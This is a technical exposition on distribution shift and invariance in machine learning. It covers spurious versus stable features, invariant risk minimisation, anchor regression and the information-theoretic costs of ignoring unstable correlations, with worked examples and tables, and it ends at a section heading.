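# Accuracy and invariance in learned models, and what a larger training set changes

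## Prediction, distribution shift and invariance

In supervised machine learning, a program uses labelled examples to fit a rule that predicts a label from an input. The standard guarantees for the rule cover new examples only if they come from the same distribution as the training examples. In practice, conditions change when, for example, a hospital buys a new scanner or a shop opens in another country, and some correlations in the training data weaken or reverse. Researchers who work on out-of-distribution generalisation study how much accuracy a rule loses under such changes, and whether training can favour the correlations that persist.

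Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the problem with a thought experiment about a neural network trained to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture and most of the camel pictures show desert, so the network can reach a low training error by labeling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". It then fails on a cow standing on a sandy beach, which a person would recognize easily. The example is based on real photographs. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran pictures of cows through the ClarifAI image tagger. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one cow by the sea, the top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal, and for another, the closest label was "mammal".

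Green backgrounds do predict cows in the training data, so the network made no mistake by that standard. A model that ignored the background would lose useful information.

### Environments and risk

An environment is a set of conditions for collecting data, such as a particular hospital, country, year or camera. Each environment $e$ has its own joint distribution $P(X^e, Y^e)$ of inputs and labels. Suppose that cows stand on pasture in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and in 90% of those from another. This small difference shows that the link between "cow" and "green" varies with the place. Practitioners usually discard this information by shuffling their data before they split it into a training set and a test set. The NIST handwriting samples, for instance, came from different writers under different conditions, and the popular MNIST version mixed them so that both sets would contain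 similar writers.

The risk of a predictor $f$ in an environment is its average loss there, $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$, where the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong a single prediction is. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model, pools the examples from all training environments and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss over the pool. Out-of-distribution risk is instead the worst risk over a larger set of environments, most of which the training data never covered:

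$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

Poor performance in a single environment is enough to give a predictor a bad score, so the score depends heavily on which environments belong to $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$. Arjovsky and colleagues at first describe the set broadly enough to include worlds in which the Sun has been switched off. No predictor could do well in every conceivable world, so the theory is useful only if it restricts what may change.

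Experimenters usually report in-distribution accuracy, measured on fresh data from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution accuracy, measured on data from a shifted distribution. Beery and colleagues measured both with camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras fixed at one spot. They trained a classifier on animal pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of pictures taken at those locations on other days and 41% of pictures from nine new locations in the same region, although the overall mix of species was similar. When they cropped each picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%. Removing the scenery therefore narrowed the gap from 22 to 12 percentage points, but the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at the original ones.

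### What can change between environments

A joint distribution factors into how often each input occurs and how the label depends on the input, $P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$, and either factor can change. In the notation of *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), covariate shift replaces $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ with $q(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, so the frequency of the inputs changes while the relation of label to input stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then used on cartoons of them, for which the correct labels are still "cat" and "dog".

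Concept shift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts from the text of a product review whether readers will mark it as helpful. If people who read book reviews tend to be cheerful, an upbeat tone may correlate with helpful votes much more strongly for books than for electronics. The same text would then have a different probability of being marked helpful depending on the product category.

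Whether a shift is covariate shift or concept shift depends on what counts as the input. In the example of the cow on the beach, the whole picture still contains the animal's shape, and anyone labelling it would write "cow", so for the whole picture this is covariate shift. If the input is only the background colour, the probability of a cow given beige has changed, and this is concept shift. A network that has in effect reduced the picture to its background therefore faces concept shift, even though $P(Y \mid X)$ has not changed for the whole picture.

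In the dialogue that closes *Invariant Risk Minimization*, one character argues that people produce most labels by looking at the input, so $P(Y \mid X)$ is close to fixed and empirical risk minimization (ERM) has a good chance of working. The other replies with the example of an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy. Because that label wasn't read from the image, its relation to the image may differ at another hospital. Even when people do label from the input, ERM needs enough data, enough model capacity and training inputs that cover the inputs met later.

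A *stable feature*, written $C$ below, has the same relation to the label in every environment under consideration. A *spurious feature*, written $S$, predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label varies between environments. Many papers call stable features "core" features. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives the example of a photograph of a boat, in which the boat is the core feature and the blue background is the spurious one. The word "spurious" can mislead, because the correlation is real in the training data and may be very strong. Whether a feature is stable or spurious also depends on the set of environments. If cows appeared only on green pasture in every environment, green would be a stable feature.

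### Why direct causes give a stable rule

A structural equation describes how a variable gets its value from its direct causes plus some noise. Arjovsky and colleagues use a system of three:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

$X_1$ causes the label $Y$, which causes $X_2$. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, for instance by holding $X_2$ constant, and every intervention creates a new environment. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$.

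A least-squares regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives the coefficient 1 for any value of $\sigma^2$. A regression on both variables gives $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ for $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ for $X_2$, which is 1/11 and 10/11 in one environment and 1/21 and 20/21 in the other. ERM on equal amounts of data from each environment gives 1/16 and 15/16, so nearly all the weight is on the effect, $X_2$. This rule has a lower training error than the one that uses only $X_1$, because $X_2$ is an almost noiseless copy of the label. If someone sets $X_2$ to one million, the ERM rule predicts a label of about 940,000, while the true label still follows $X_1$ and stays near zero. Because $X_2$ can be made arbitrarily large, any rule that puts weight on it has infinite out-of-distribution risk.

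*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) considers a label whose value is set by $Y = g(\text{direct causes}, \text{noise})$. An intervention on a variable other than $Y$ changes neither $g$ nor the noise, so the distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes stays the same.

All of this assumes that the mechanism producing the label does not change. The assumption rules out interventions on $Y$ itself or on a hidden confounder, an unobserved variable that influences both the label and the inputs. Arjovsky and colleagues relax it slightly by letting the amount of noise in $Y$ vary within limits, as long as the expected value of $Y$ given its causes stays the same. If a hospital adopts a new definition of a disease, the assumption fails, and the same causes no longer predict the label in the same way.

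Invariance also requires the set of causes to be complete and each cause to be direct. Suppose that rain and fertiliser both determine a harvest, but the data include only rain. In a region where farmers fertilise more in wet years, rain will appear to have a larger effect than it does elsewhere, although it is a true cause in both places. Indirect causes are a similar problem because an intervention can break the link between them and the label. Peters and colleagues give small causal graphs in which omitting a cause or using an indirect one can destroy the invariance.

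The features a model should use are often not causes of the label. Wang and Veitch discuss a system that screened for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the blood vessels in the eye, at 11 clinics in Thailand. Room lighting, worn cameras and uneven use of eye drops all affected the photographs, but a sensible model should base its predictions on damaged vessels instead. Damaged vessels are an effect of the disease, and the chance of disease given some sign of damage can still differ between clinics if the disease is more common in one of them. Wang and Veitch work out three families of causal structure in which part of the input is unaffected by nuisance factors such as lighting. That part consists of exactly the direct causes of the label in only one of the three. Stable features are therefore the same as direct causes only under particular assumptions, which one has to check case by case.

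### The invariant predictor

With images one cannot simply pick variables, because no single pixel is a cause of anything interesting. One looks instead for a representation $\Phi$, a function that turns the raw input into features, and puts a classifier $w$ on top of it. In the definition of Arjovsky and colleagues, $\Phi$ elicits an invariant predictor if one and the same $w$ minimises the risk in every environment at once. For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses, the best classifier is a conditional expectation, and the definition becomes

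$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every pair of environments $e, e'$ and every value $h$ that occurs in both. A representation that keeps only the background fails this test if the share of cows among green pictures differs from country to country. One that keeps only the animal's shape passes if a given shape means "cow" equally often everywhere.

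Other researchers use "invariant" for different conditions, and Wang and Veitch point out that these often contradict one another. One popular family of methods requires $\Phi(X)$ itself to have the same distribution in all environments. If a disease is far more common at one clinic than at another, a representation can meet this requirement only by discarding some information about who has the disease.

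A predictor can also be invariant but useless for prediction. If $\Phi$ maps every picture to the same value, the invariance condition requires only that the average label be equal across environments. A model that answers "50% cow" for every picture meets this condition if half the pictures in each environment show cows, but fails if the proportion differs between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call the empty regression in their three-variable example "invariant, but of weak predictive power". The sensible target is the most accurate invariant predictor. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a training method that seeks low error subject to invariance across the training environments.

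### Four ways to enlarge a training set

Whether more data helps depends on what one adds, and people use the phrase for at least four things:

- More examples from the same mixture. The photographer takes ten times as many pictures on the same farms, with the same share of cows on grass. Every correlation in the data, spurious ones included, becomes easier to estimate precisely.
- More environments. New pictures come from countries or farms that the old set did not cover, and the link between animal and background may differ there.
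- More exceptions. An exception is a training example on which the spurious feature points to the wrong label, such as a cow on sand or a camel on grass. Adding these on purpose weakens the correlation in the pool.
- More observed variables. The number of examples stays the same and each one carries more information: the farmer who recorded only rain now records fertiliser too.

The number of exceptions is also separate from their share. Waterbirds is a synthetic dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that 240 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, or 5%, show a bird on the wrong background. Doubling the whole training set would raise the number of exceptions to 480 and leave their share at 5%. Adding only 240 more exceptions would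 also raise the number to 480, but their share would rise to about 9.5%.

Real collections tend to grow in several of these ways at once, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which one changed the accuracy. Beery and colleagues varied two of them separately. Accuracy at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the cropped pictures from their ten training locations, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. When they varied the number of training locations from one to ten, performance at new locations was stable from two upwards. They still expected the gap to narrow with many more than ten locations, which they did not test.

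### Learning a feature and relying on it

A model can learn a stable feature, such as the appearance of a bird, and still let the background override it. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this on Waterbirds with a network trained by ERM. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, was 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. A network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds scored 38.4% with backgrounds and 94% without them.

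The bird detectors may not depend on the networks' earlier training on ImageNet, a large general image collection, because the researchers found something similar in networks without that training. They stacked an easy image, a handwritten 0 or 1, on top of a harder one, and made the easy image agree with the label in every training example. Worst-group accuracy was 0%. Yet on two of their three datasets, a simple classifier fitted to the network's internal features on balanced data could identify the class of the harder image with high accuracy.

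A spurious feature can also stay in the network after the stable one has taken over the output. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built artificial data in which a complicated, stable function of the input fixes the label exactly and a simpler, spurious function agrees with it most of the time. They measured how closely the network's output followed each function and, separately, how well a refitted last layer could decode each one. With an unlimited stream of fresh examples, the network eventually fitted the stable function perfectly, even when the two functions agreed 99% of the time, but it kept representing the spurious one. Finding a feature inside a model is therefore only weak evidence that the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes the same point about linear probes, the simple classifiers that researchers fit to a network's internal activity.

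Reliance has a sharper definition. A model $h$ relies on $S$ if its output changes with $S$ while $C$ stays fixed. Write $\bar h(C)$ for the model's output averaged over $S$ at a given $C$. An appendix to *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the squared error in deployment into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(h - Y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\bar h(C) - Y)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(h - \bar h(C))^2]$$

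The last term is the penalty for relying on $S$, and it is positive whenever the output varies with $S$. The split holds if, in deployment, $S$ carries no information about the label beyond what $C$ gives. If $S$ still carries such information, a model that ignores it may lose accuracy.

How much accuracy does a predictor lose in its training environments by ignoring an unstable correlation, and when does it lose none? When does a larger training set, in any of the four senses, make an ordinarily trained model rely on the stable feature instead of the spurious one?

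## What a model gives up when it ignores an unstable correlation

In the linear system of Arjovsky and colleagues, we can calculate the exact loss in a few lines of arithmetic. In one training environment, the label's noise, $N = Y - X_1$, has variance 10, and the noise in $X_2$, $M = X_2 - Y$, has variance 1. $N$ and $M$ are independent of each other and of $X_1$.

The stable rule predicts $X_1$. It misses the label by exactly $N$, so its expected squared error is 10.

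A rule that also uses $X_2$ can estimate part of the miss, because $X_2 - X_1 = N + M$. The variance of this difference is 11, of which $N$ contributes 10, so the best estimate of $N$ is 10/11 of the difference. Adding that estimate to $X_1$ gives

$$\hat Y = X_1 + \tfrac{10}{11}(X_2 - X_1) = \tfrac{1}{11}X_1 + \tfrac{10}{11}X_2$$

The remaining error is $\tfrac{1}{11}N - \tfrac{10}{11}M$, with variance $10/121 + 100/121 = 10/11$. Ignoring $X_2$ therefore makes the squared error eleven times as large in this environment.

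Suppose that $X_2$ comes from a sensor that wears out, so that the variance of $M$ rises from 1 to $v$ while the rule keeps its old weights. Its error becomes $(10 + 100v)/121$, so the noise variance has to grow twelvefold, to $v = 12$, before the error reaches the stable rule's 10. In general, if the label noise has variance $n$ and the noise in $X_2$ has variance $m$ during training, the two rules have equal error at $v = n + 2m$.

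Other changes do damage sooner. If the sensor adds a constant to every reading, the two rules have equal error when the constant is $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.3, which is less than one standard deviation of $X_2$ in training (about 4.6). If the sign flips, so that $X_2 = -Y + M$, the rule on both inputs has an error of about 70, compared with 20 for always predicting zero.

For the worn sensor, the error grows by $(10/11)^2(v - 1)$, which is the squared weight on $X_2$ times the added noise. *GRIT* (2025) derives a bound for classifiers that also separates the size of the shift from the predictor's sensitivity to unstable directions. A stable predictor is not sensitive to those directions, but its risk can still change if the frequency of the stable features changes.

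The risk of a predictor that uses only $X_1$ can also change because the label gets noisier. With label noise of variance 20, the best weight on $X_1$ alone is still 1, but the error is 20 instead of 10. The predictor is therefore invariant even though its risk changes. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) contrasts IRM with risk extrapolation, a training method that penalises differences in risk between environments. Risk extrapolation would penalise the causal rule here.

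### The loss measured as information

Classifiers usually train on log loss, also called cross-entropy, which charges a prediction the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. The lowest log loss that any predictor can reach from inputs $Z$ is the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid Z)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains once $Z$ is known. The price of using the stable feature $C$ without the spurious feature $S$ is therefore

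$$H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, S) = I(Y; S \mid C)$$

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information $S$ adds about the label once $C$ is known, and is never negative. It compares the best possible predictors, so it excludes errors from a limited sample. In the linear example it is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 11$, or about 1.7 bits.

A model gives up nothing by ignoring $S$ when $C$ predicts the label as well as $C$ and $S$ do together. This is always the case when $C$ determines the label, because the model can't give up more than $H(Y \mid C)$, which is then zero. If an animal's shape leaves no doubt that it is a cow, the grass behind it adds nothing, even if every cow in the training set stands on grass. The model can also give up nothing when labels are noisy, provided that $S$ carries no information about the noise. A strong correlation between $S$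 and the label therefore doesn't guarantee that a model gives up much by ignoring $S$.

It becomes expensive when $C$ leaves a lot of doubt and $S$ resolves it. Take a binary label with equal classes, a spurious feature that matches it 90% of the time, and a stable feature whose mistakes are independent of the spurious feature's mistakes:

| Stable feature is right | Price in log loss | Best accuracy with $C$ | Best accuracy with $C$ and $S$ |
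|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 0.41 bits | 75% | 90% |
| 99% of the time | 0.02 bits | 99% | 99% |

In the second row, $S$ still sharpens the probabilities but never affects the predicted label, so ignoring it raises log loss without changing accuracy.

A label is often uncertain because nobody recorded one of its causes. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) discusses a model that learned to predict deaths from pneumonia using data on hospital patients. Patients with asthma died less often in those data because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. The developers meant the model to help decide whom to admit, and its lower risk estimate for asthmatics would have been dangerous for that purpose. Discarding asthma as an input would lose information about who died in the original data. If the data had included intensive-care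 status, the model could have kept asthma, because the risk of death given pneumonia, asthma and intensive care would have stayed the same under a new admission policy.

### How the definition of invariance changes the price

Several sets of features can be stable at once, and the direct causes of the label are not always the most accurate of them. In a toy example from *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026), the rule that uses the direct causes has a risk of 1 however large the shift is. A rule that uses a different set of features, also invariant between the training and test distributions, has a risk of 1/2. Assuming that only the direct causes are invariant would therefore double the risk in this example.

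Choosing a predictor by its training error can also lead to a higher worst-case error. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes a case where a selection rule picks a predictor for its lower training error and gets a worst-case error of 3/4. The optimal invariant set, known as the stable blanket, has a worst-case error of 2/3.

The price can also appear where $I(Y;S \mid C)$ is zero, if one asks for a different kind of invariance. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, call a representation $Z$ invariant if it carries no information about an attribute $A$, which may be the environment an example came from. They place every representation on a plane, with its information about the label on one axis and its information about $A$ on the other, and ask which points are reachable. To isolate the conflict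 between the two aims, they assume that the input determines both the label and the attribute. For a binary label and a binary attribute, the most information that a fully invariant representation can keep is

$$\max_{Z:\, I(A;Z)=0} I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - \Delta \cdot H(A), \qquad \Delta = |P(Y=1 \mid A=0) - P(Y=1 \mid A=1)|$$

Suppose that two clinics see equally many patients, that 30% are ill at one and 10% at the other, and that an eye photograph determines the diagnosis. Now replace the photograph with a score that is uniform between 0 and 1 at both clinics, where the ill patients are exactly those scoring below 0.3 at the first clinic and below 0.1 at the second. The score reveals nothing about which clinic a patient attends. Everyone scoring below 0.1 is ill and no one scoring above 0.3 is, but for the fifth of patients in between, the diagnosis depends on the clinic. Each of them has one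 bit of uncertainty left, which averages to 0.2 bits across all patients, compared with 0.72 bits before the score is known. According to the theorem, no representation that hides the clinic can leave less uncertainty.

Under Arjovsky and colleagues' definition of invariance, a model gives up nothing on the same problem, because the photograph determines the diagnosis at both clinics and one classifier is therefore optimal at both. The 0.2-bit loss comes entirely from requiring that the representation contain no information about where the patient was examined. That requirement makes sense for privacy or for some notions of fairness, but when it is used to protect against distribution shift, it can discard a stable feature.

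For regression, Zhao and colleagues measure squared error and ask that the representation explain none of the variance of $A$. The resulting error is at least $\rho^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the label and the attribute. They also bound what is possible when the representation may explain a share $\alpha$ of the attribute's variance. For $\rho \ge 0$ and $\alpha \le \rho^2$, their formula simplifies to

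$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} \le \left(\rho\sqrt{\alpha} + \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(1-\alpha)}\right)^2$$

When the features are Gaussian, some representation attains the bound. With $\rho = 0.5$, full invariance leaves 75% of the label's variance explained. This rises to 93% if the representation may keep about 6% of the attribute's variance, and to 100% if it may keep 25%. Most of the loss therefore comes from the last step to exact invariance, and a small tolerance avoids it.

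Federici, Tomioka and Forré, in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference of 2021, describe a shift with a variable $t$ that records whether an example belongs to the training or the test data. The total shift splits into covariate shift and concept shift:

$$I(X,Y;\,t) = I(X;\,t) + I(Y;\,t \mid X)$$

If there is any concept shift, no single model can fit both the training and test distributions perfectly. The training error and the test error must add up to at least $I(Y;t \mid X)/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the smaller of the two distributions' shares of the data. A flexible model that fits the training distribution perfectly therefore has a test error of at least this amount.

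A representation can lower the test error by discarding the part of the input whose relation to the label changes between training and test. The test error is then at most the sum of two terms: the predictive information the representation discards, and the mismatch between the classifier and the new relation between the representation and the label. If the representation keeps $C$ and drops $S$, the discarded information is again $I(Y;S \mid C)$, now measured in the test environment.

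The linear example shows both terms at its break-even point, $v = 12$, where both of the old rules have an error of 10. A rule refitted to the new conditions would have an error of $10v/(10+v)$, or about 5.5. The stable rule does worse because it ignores the information $X_2$ still carries, and the other rule because it gives $X_2$ too much weight.

Federici and colleagues compare three meanings of invariance with respect to the environment $e$:

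| Name | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | $I(e;Z)=0$ | The representation carries no information about the environment |
| Sufficiency | $I(Y;e \mid Z)=0$ | Once the representation is known, the environment says nothing more about the label |
| Separation | $I(e;Z \mid Y)=0$ | Among examples with the same label, the representation has the same distribution everywhere |

IRM is designed to achieve sufficiency, while Zhao and colleagues analyse independence. Which condition is appropriate depends on how the environments differ. In tests on coloured digits, sufficiency lowered the test error when the environments differed in how often each digit appeared, and separation failed. When the environments differed directly in how often each label appeared, separation was the only one of the three conditions that lowered the mismatch without discarding the whole image. Wang and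 Veitch reach a compatible conclusion from causal graphs. In their retinopathy example, the distribution of vessel damage among patients with the same diagnosis is stable, which corresponds to separation.

Subbaswamy and colleagues define stability on a causal graph. They mark the arrows that may change between environments and call a distribution of the label stable if it is the same in every environment with that graph. Their hierarchy has three levels, which differ in how precisely a method can cut the marked arrows out of a prediction:

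1. Conditional distributions. The method chooses which observed features to use and which to ignore. This often cuts stable paths along with unstable ones.
2. Interventional distributions. The method computes what the features would say about the label if someone had set certain variables by hand. This removes every arrow into those variables.
3. Counterfactual distributions. The method removes a single arrow. In a linear model, it can subtract the effect of one variable from another, as in $Z^* = Z - \lambda X$, and predict from the corrected value.

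In one example, the aim is to diagnose pneumonia from a chest X-ray and its style, such as orientation and colouring. Styles differ between hospital departments, and nobody recorded the department. Using either the X-ray or its style opens a path through the unstable arrow, so the only stable prediction at level 1 is the overall rate of pneumonia, which leaves out all the information in the data about the individual patient. Most methods that look for invariant subsets of features work at level 1. At level 2, setting the style by intervention removes the unstable arrow, so the model can use the X-ray.

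Higher levels require more knowledge. A level 1 distribution can always be learned from the training data, but interventional and counterfactual distributions sometimes cannot, even with unlimited data. Counterfactuals also require assumptions about the form of the equations.

### Small shifts and large ones

For linear Gaussian systems with mean zero, Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that a stable predictor has the same squared error however strong the unstable arrows are. The best predictor for a given environment has that same error when the unstable arrows have strength zero. If there is a single unstable arrow and the best predictor can use it, that predictor's error falls toward zero as the arrow gets stronger. The stable predictor therefore gives up the most accuracy where the unstable correlation is strongest. A predictor fitted on all features in one environment beats the stable one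 over an interval of strengths around the training value, but its error rises quickly outside that interval.

Whether the interval is wide enough depends on where the model will be used. In one simulation, the strength of the unstable arrow followed a normal distribution centred on its training value of 5. The predictor with all features did better on average as long as the standard deviation was below about 3.1, but its worst case was worse at every standard deviation tested.

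They found the same pattern in 17,379 hourly records from a bike-sharing scheme. They trained random forests on one season to predict the square root of the number of rentals and tested them on the other three. One forest used all four weather measurements, and the other used only humidity and wind speed, which a search for invariant features had picked out.

| | All features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
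| Median squared error, training season | 37 | 41 |
| Average squared error, other seasons | 51 | 58 |
| Range of squared errors, other seasons | 105 | 35 |

The search had used held-out data from all four seasons, which should have favoured the stable model, but it still did worse on average than the other model. Its errors varied much less, however. Four seasons are a small sample of environments, and the stable model might do better on average if changes were rarer and larger.

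Between these two options there is a continuous range. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, give a method that moves along it. An anchor is a variable that comes from outside the system and makes the training data vary, such as the location or the experimental batch. Write $r = Y - X^\top b$ for the residual of a linear rule with coefficients $b$, and $P_A r$ for the part of it that a linear function of the anchors can predict. If the anchor is a label for the environment, $P_A r$ is just the average residual in each environment. Anchor regression minimises

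$$\mathbb{E}[(r - P_A r)^2] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[(P_A r)^2]$$

At $\gamma = 1$ the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ penalizes rules that are off by different amounts in different environments. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the method becomes instrumental-variables regression, which recovers the causal coefficients if the anchors affect the label only through the inputs.

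The main theorem is that this penalised loss equals the worst squared error over a set of shifts. The shifts point in the directions the anchors moved the training data, and $\gamma$ limits their squared size relative to the movement seen in training, so a larger $\gamma$ protects against larger shifts.

Their example has an anchor $A$ that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, a hidden variable $H$, and the equations $X = A + H + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$, where $H$ and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of $X$ is 1. Ordinary least squares gives 5/3, because $X$ also carries information about $H$. For a test environment that replaces $A$ with a fixed shift $t$, a rule with coefficient $1 + \delta$ has the error

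$$1 + (2 - \delta)^2 + \delta^2(1 + t^2)$$

Setting $t^2 = \gamma$ and minimising gives $\delta = 2/(2 + \gamma)$, so anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ uses the coefficient 9/7. The errors are:

| Shift $t$ | Ordinary least squares | Anchor regression, $\gamma = 5$ | Causal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1 (as in training) | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 4.35 | 5.00 |
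| 3 | 7.22 | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5.00 |

The causal rule is better than ordinary least squares only for shifts more than twice as large as those in training, and better than anchor regression only for shifts more than about 3.5 times as large. At the size of shift seen in training, anchor regression, which protects against moderate shifts, has a squared error 0.43 higher than ordinary least squares. The causal rule, which protects against every possible shift, has a squared error 1.33 higher, about three times the increase.

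*Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) suggests choosing $\gamma$ by leaving out one training environment at a time and taking the value with the best worst-case result on the environments left out. This works if future shifts resemble the differences between the training environments, but the data cannot guarantee that they will. IRM's penalty weight also balances error against invariance, but IRM has no theorem relating that weight to a size of shift.

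The direction of the shift matters as well as its size. In a second example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the shift acts on the hidden variable $H$ instead of $X$, and the causal coefficient had a larger error than both ordinary least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift. A shift in $H$ changes $X$ and $Y$ together, so the non-causal part of their correlation helps predict $Y$.

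Anchor regression uses observed variation to choose which directions of shift to guard against. A common alternative guards against every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* points out that a distance large enough to cover the relevant shifts may also include changes that the underlying mechanism could never produce. Guarding against those impossible changes then makes the predictor less accurate.

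### Refitting the spurious feature in a new environment

Everything so far assumes that the rule is fixed before anyone sees the new environment. In the linear example, unlabelled data from that environment would be enough to correct the rule, because one can use them to measure the variance of $X_2 - X_1$, which is $10 + v$. If that variance is 22, then $v$ is 12, the best weights are 6/11 on $X_1$ and 5/11 on $X_2$, and the error falls from 10 to about 5.5. This calculation assumes that the label noise still has variance 10 and that $X_2$ is still the label plus independent noise.

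Eastwood and colleagues (2023) turn this idea into a classification method in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*. A stable predictor first assigns a provisional label, called a pseudo-label, to each unlabelled example from the new environment. A second classifier learns to predict these pseudo-labels from the spurious feature alone. Training both parts jointly on the pseudo-labels would achieve nothing, because the stable predictor already agrees with its own output.

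The pseudo-labels contain errors, and the method corrects for them. Let $\hat Y$ be a pseudo-label drawn at random with the probability that the stable predictor gives, and let $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ be the shares of correct pseudo-labels in classes 0 and 1. Then

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S) = \frac{P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S) + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}$$

The method can estimate $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ from the stable predictor's probabilities, without true labels. It then adds the log-odds from both features and subtracts the log-odds of the base rate, so that the base rate doesn't count twice.

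Suppose the classes are equally common and the stable feature is right 75% of the time. The spurious feature usually matched the label in training but now matches it only 10% of the time. A random pseudo-label is correct with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$. Among examples whose spurious feature indicates class 1, 40% of the pseudo-labels are class 1, so the relation looks very weak. The correction gives $(0.4 + 0.625 - 1)/0.25 = 0.1$, the true share of class 1 among these examples. The combined classifier can then treat the spurious feature as evidence for the opposite class and reach an accuracy of 90%.

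The result needs four conditions:

- The relation between the stable feature and the label is the same in the new environment.
- The stable feature says something about the label there, however little.
- The stable predictor is calibrated, so that of the examples to which it gives a probability of 70%, 70% do belong to the class.
- Given the label, the stable and spurious features are independent.

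With enough unlabelled data, the combined classifier approaches the best possible one for the new environment. A weak stable feature slows learning but doesn't prevent this. In the paper's analysis, the efficiency of a pseudo-label relative to a true label is $\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1$, which is a quarter in the example above.

The fourth condition is the hardest to check. If the stable predictor tends to misclassify pictures with a certain background, the second classifier learns those mistakes as if they were facts about the background. Some useful features also have no predictive value on their own. If the label is 1 exactly when two independent coin flips differ, neither flip alone helps predict the label, so fitting a classifier to each flip separately doesn't improve accuracy.

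On artificial data built like the example, ERM reached a test accuracy of 9.9%, IRM 74.9% and the new method 89.2%. The new method also reached 88.6% on a second artificial dataset that breaks the independence condition. Eastwood and colleagues don't yet know which weaker condition would explain this. On Colored MNIST, the standard coloured-digit test, the method reached 88.1%. The gains on more realistic images were smaller. On PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, refitting added two to three points in each of the four styles. On Camelyon17, a medical dataset, all the methods did about equally well once properly tuned.

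The method also needs a batch of examples that all come from the new environment, and a stable predictor to start from. These experiments used IRM's penalty to make the predictor stable, so the repair is limited by how well IRM finds invariance.

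## Invariant risk minimisation and its limits

If nobody knows in advance which features are stable, a training method has to find them by comparing environments. Invariant causal prediction (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) does this by trying every subset of the input variables. For each subset, it regresses the label on those variables in each environment and tests whether the residuals, the errors left over, have the same distribution in all environments. The method reports only the variables shared by every subset that passes the test.

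This makes the method cautious. In simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues, it rejected most candidate causes, so it put little weight on spurious variables but made large errors on the real causes. The test can also be too strict. In their linear system with $X_1$ and $X_2$, the stable rule's residuals have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so with enough data the method rejects every rule, including the stable one.

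The number of subsets doubles with every added variable. Twenty variables have about a million subsets, and the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit have about $10^{236}$. A faster search wouldn't make the method work on images, though. The same pixel may fall on a cow's ear in one picture and on grass in the next, so no subset of pixels is likely to be stable.

### From a constraint to a penalty

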